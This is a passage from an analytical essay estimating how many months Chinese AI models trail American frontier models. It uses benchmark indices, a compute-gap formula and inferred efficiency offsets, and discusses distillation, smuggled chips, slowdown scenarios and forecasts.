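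In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), McGuire took the assessment to mean that K3 was about six months behind in cyber. He put Chinese models overall six to eight months behind. A six-month lag could produce a score of 20 to nothing, because a model's success rate on a hard task can go from zero to half within one or two releases. For example, Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, came out in October and performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That is a lag of four months, or five if measured to the date Moonshot published the weights.

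### Why the measurements disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the tests contain. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and K3 is very good at both. Moonshot's announcement had a similar emphasis, with 24 of its 35 benchmarks testing vision or agent tasks. Across all 35, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. None of the benchmarks covered cyberattacks or very long documents. Moonshot also left out FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

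The trend in the lag can therefore vary widely with the choice of index. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to the lag of open-weight models on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on that date, but he didn't believe the result. When he repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks and averaged the results, the lag was almost flat at just under five months for the whole period.

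*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) objects to any fixed set of benchmarks, because people design each benchmark for the models available at the time. Once both sides score near 100 percent on an old test, the gap on it vanishes, whatever the gap on other tests. The choice of test probably also explains why Gradient Flow writes that the overall lead has changed hands more than once since early 2025, while Epoch AI's index has had only American models at the top. But Gradient Flow also sees a large American lead in coding agents that is not closing.

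The measured lag also depends on which date counts as a model's release. Raschka uses the day the developer publishes the model's weights. Customers could use K3.1 Pro in October, so by date of first use it was only one to two months behind Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September.

Epoch AI's index is the best single guide to overall capability because it is the broadest and nobody can choose its weights. But its average lag of seven months is out of date, and newer results on the same index show a lag closer to four or five months.

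### The lag that a compute gap alone would produce

Let G be the compute gap, the number of times more compute the leader has. Let g be the factor by which each side's compute grows in a year, and s the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls in a year. Effective compute then grows by a factor of s × g each year. If both sides use the same methods, the follower always has 1/G of the leader's effective compute, which is what the leader had T years earlier, where

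(s × g)^T = G

Taking logarithms gives

T = ln G / ln(s × g)

With a tenfold compute gap and compute growing fourfold a year, the lag is about 11 months if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, which is close to the estimate for pre-training alone. The lag falls to about 7.5 months if efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's best guess with post-training included.

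Fourfold growth may be too high an estimate because, although Anthropic's spending has grown at that rate, part of the increase paid for expensive short-term capacity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With g at 2.5, the lag would be about 14 months if s is 3 and 9 months if s is 10.

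Either way, a follower with a tenth of the compute and no better methods would be roughly a year behind or less. A lag of seven months is short mostly because the leader's earlier models are so recent and take so little compute to match. Many people read it as proof of remarkable efficiency or large-scale theft because they would expect a much longer lag.

### Inferring the offset

If the follower has an offset k, the gap in effective compute is G / k instead of G. Rearranging the same equation gives

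k = G / (s × g)^T

where T is now the observed lag in years. The table shows the result for g = 4.

| Compute gap | 7-month lag, s = 3 | 7-month lag, s = 10 | 3-month lag, s = 3 | 3-month lag, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 10.7 | 8.0 |

These are illustrations rather than measurements. They assume that capability depends only on effective compute, that growth is steady and that both sides put the same share of their compute into training. The table still shows what a claim about the offset implies. For example, a seven-month lag, tenfold yearly progress and a fivefold gap together imply that Chinese developers are the less efficient side.

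The lag can be short even if the offset is small. A follower with no offset would be three months behind if the leader had only 1.9 to 2.5 times as much compute. Chinese developers are probably further behind in compute than that, but the example shows how sensitive the estimated offset is to G, which nobody outside the companies knows well.

Epoch AI's data allow a rough check that doesn't depend on G, because they include training compute estimates for two models with nearly equal scores. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 scored 141.8 on the index, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, scored 141.6. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude, about eight times as much. Three months of general progress would account for a factor of 1.3 if s is 3 and 1.8 if s is 10, which leaves a factor of 4.6 to 6.2.

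That is near the top of what the lag implies for a tenfold gap, but I would not put much weight on one pair. The figure for the R1 update is the same as for the original R1, so it may leave out some of the extra reinforcement learning. Each score also has a margin of error of two or three points. The comparison covers only the training runs, not the experiments behind them. If DeepSeek learned from American models' answers, as the American agencies allege, the saving includes whatever it gained from them.

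### Measuring the gap in points

The lag is a flawed measure of the offset because it shrinks whenever the leader speeds up. With a tenfold compute gap, s at 10 and g at 4, the lag is 7.5 months. If the whole field began making two years' progress every year, the lag would fall to under four months, even though neither the compute gap nor the offset had changed.

Frontier progress seems to have sped up, so the same gap in capability is now a shorter lag in time. GPT-4 scored about 126 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, a rise of about 10.5 points a year. Since January 2026, open-weight models have been 8 points behind the frontier on average, which Epoch AI equates with four months. At the earlier pace, 8 points would have been nine months.

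Points are the better measure here because a given gap in points corresponds to the same ratio of effective compute however fast the field is moving. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, uses Epoch AI's chart to estimate the gap at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 (when DeepSeek released R1) and 9 in November 2025. It also gives later scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, a gap of 5.

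Chinese developers therefore did most of their catching up before 2025, and the gap has since moved up and down without a clear trend. The latest figures fit this pattern. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and Fable 5.2 scores 174. If Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5.1 on this index, as it does on the one Raschka used, it is again 8 points behind Fable 5.2.

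Suppose the 10.5 points a year between 2023 and 2025 reflected effective compute growing 12- to 40-fold a year, the same rates as before. A gap of 8 points is a 7- to 17-fold gap in effective compute. With a tenfold compute gap, the offset would be 0.6 to 1.5. K3's gap of 5 points would give an offset of 1.7 to 3.1. Using the four-month lag in the formula instead would give 2.9 to 4.4.

The conversion is crude because GPT-4's score has a margin of error of several points in each direction, and the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 may have changed how many points a given increase in compute adds. But it is fairly clear that a correction would make the estimated offset smaller. Estimates of s come mostly from data up to 2025, and if progress has accelerated since, combining them with lags measured in 2026 makes the offset look larger than it is.

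### Other ways the lag can mislead

American developers sometimes hold back models for months. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, selected customers got it on 7 April, and the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment, puts the true gap at about six months. Kimi K2.6 slightly beat Claude Opus 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index two months after Opus came out, but the comment counts the gap as larger because Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February.

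The offset should be calculated from the dates when each side finished its model, rather than released it. Chinese developers also test their models before release, though probably for less time. If American developers wait two months longer on average, a measured lag of three months means an actual lag of five, and the offset for a tenfold gap falls from 4.0–5.4 to 2.2–3.6.

Tuning a model to popular benchmarks also makes the offset look larger than it is. Longer reasoning has the same effect, because it only moves compute from training to use. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* judges K3 less efficient in its reasoning than the American models.

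If estimates of Chinese compute leave out some chips, they overstate the compute gap and therefore the inferred offset. The White House says that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the interview with McGuire. If counting such chips halved the compute gap, the inferred offset would also halve.

All of these errors exaggerate the offset, but others could understate it. Slower growth in compute would raise the estimate. With g at 2.5, a seven-month lag and a tenfold gap give 1.5 to 3.1 instead of 1.2 to 2.3. Some Chinese developers also have much less than a tenth of the leader's compute. MiniMax spent about 1/22 as much as Anthropic on research and development compute in 2025, so it would need a larger offset to have the same lag.

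An offset of about 1.5 to 3 seems most plausible for the best Chinese developers, based on the newer measurements on Epoch AI's index and allowing for some held-back models and hidden chips. It could be as low as 1. An offset of ten, which would cancel the compute gap, doesn't fit any of the evidence unless the gap is much larger than tenfold.

### Home-grown and American-derived capability

Even a precise estimate of the offset would not show where it came from. SCSP, which argues for stronger action against distillation, concedes that benchmark data cannot distinguish gains due to Chinese engineering from gains due to distillation.

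Anthropic and McGuire are more confident. Anthropic writes that Chinese laboratories have "world-class talent" and that a lack of compute holds them back. It says they stay close by exploiting loopholes in the export controls and by distilling American models. McGuire largely agrees, and adds that China is becoming more dependent on American technology as it keeps up. Neither estimates how much each factor contributes, and both favour tighter controls.

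tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, propose a way to sort the causes. Home-grown capability comes from domestic compute, talent and data. American-derived capability comes from smuggled compute, distillation, training tasks bought from American suppliers, espionage and returning staff, and the use of American models in research. They single out distillation because it may matter a lot and because American companies could do something about it.

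Smuggled chips shrink the compute gap itself, while the other items on the list help offset it, so a calculation has to count them separately. Because the contributions multiply, it makes sense to compare them on a logarithmic scale, as Gundlach and colleagues did for algorithms. With a tenfold gap by ownership, a seven-month lag and an s of 3, the remaining gap in effective compute is 4.3-fold, which means the original gap has narrowed by a factor of 2.3. If hidden and rented chips cut the gap from tenfold to fivefold, they account for about four-fifths of the narrowing. Better methods, distillation and espionage together account for the rest, a factor of less than 1.2.

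If Chinese developers have no hidden chips, the offset is the full factor of 2.3. Distillation alone could plausibly explain most of that if it saves a strong developer about half its compute, which would leave little for theft or superior Chinese algorithms to explain. Chinese algorithms could still be good, because the offset excludes savings that American developers share.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives theft a much larger role, describing a Chinese strategy in which smuggled chips and stolen advances keep China one or two years behind rather than four or five. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a four-year lag requires a gap in effective compute of more than 20,000-fold. Today's gap is nowhere near that large. It could become so over time, but if American compute grew fourfold a year and Chinese compute only twofold, a tenfold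 gap would take about eleven years to grow that wide.

### What would happen if American developers slowed down

tilmanr and Schaeffer think that the lag in months is less informative than how it would change if American developers slowed down. Some researchers and company heads want such a slowdown, which they call pacing, to leave more time for work on safety. The usual objection is that China would overtake. *America First*, an essay from August 2026, observes that people who make this objection sometimes also say that Chinese developers depend on copying American models. If the second claim is right, Chinese progress would slow as well.

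The formula can show roughly how much this matters. Suppose the gap in effective compute is 8.6-fold, which corresponds to a seven-month lag when methods improve tenfold a year. If American developers stopped making progress and Chinese developers continued at the same pace, the Chinese developers would catch up in seven months. If their methods improved only threefold a year without new American work to learn from, catching up would take about ten months. If Washington also cut off chip supplies, so that their compute only doubled each year, it would take about fourteen.

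Under these assumptions, dependence on American models delays the crossover by some months but doesn't prevent it. Followers could keep learning from existing American models during a halt, so the first part of the catch-up might hardly slow. A partial slowdown is more favourable to the leader than a halt. If American effective compute kept growing at half its usual logarithmic rate, about 6-fold a year, a Chinese developer that managed only 6-fold growth on its own would never close the gap.

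*America First* points out that companies could delay public releases while continuing to improve their models internally. Chinese developers would then have less to distil, and the lag measured from public releases would shrink even as the true lag grew.

Nobody has measured what share of a Chinese model's ability derives from American models, a statistic that *America First* calls for, among others. In principle, a developer could measure it by training two versions of one model, one with American models' outputs and one without, and comparing the compute each needed to reach the same score. Only a developer with a large cluster could do this at the frontier, and none has published such a test.

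### Forecasts

Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the capability gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of making more chips in China. It was much less sure about the longer run. It also cited Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, who had said that the gap might actually be widening. He is unusually well placed to judge, but a company head who wants more chips also has a reason to say the gap is growing.

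Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. If the current lag is seven months, the gap in effective compute would have to grow only by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 for the lag to reach nine. If the lag is three months, Raschka's figure, the gap would have to grow by a factor of 3.5 to 6.3, which seems a lot to expect soon.

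Slower growth in Chinese compute would add to the lag gradually, by 0.9 to 1.4 months a year if American compute grows fourfold a year and Chinese compute threefold. Gradient Flow expects the disadvantage to compound, because developers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and so improve their methods more slowly.

The dissenters mostly extend trend lines. If trends on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index continued, Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot would pass Anthropic as early as February. Mozilla found that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But the essay that calculated the late 2027 crossover found none on Epoch AI's index, and the date Dborin projected for a crossover has already passed without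 one.

CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* argues instead that China has the resources and talent to reach advanced AI within a handful of years whatever Washington does. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* also expects China to get there, but holds that export controls have slowed it substantially and would have slowed it more if officials had acted sooner. A forecast that China will reach a given level of capability is compatible with a constant or even growing lag, because a country nine months behind still reaches that level nine months later.
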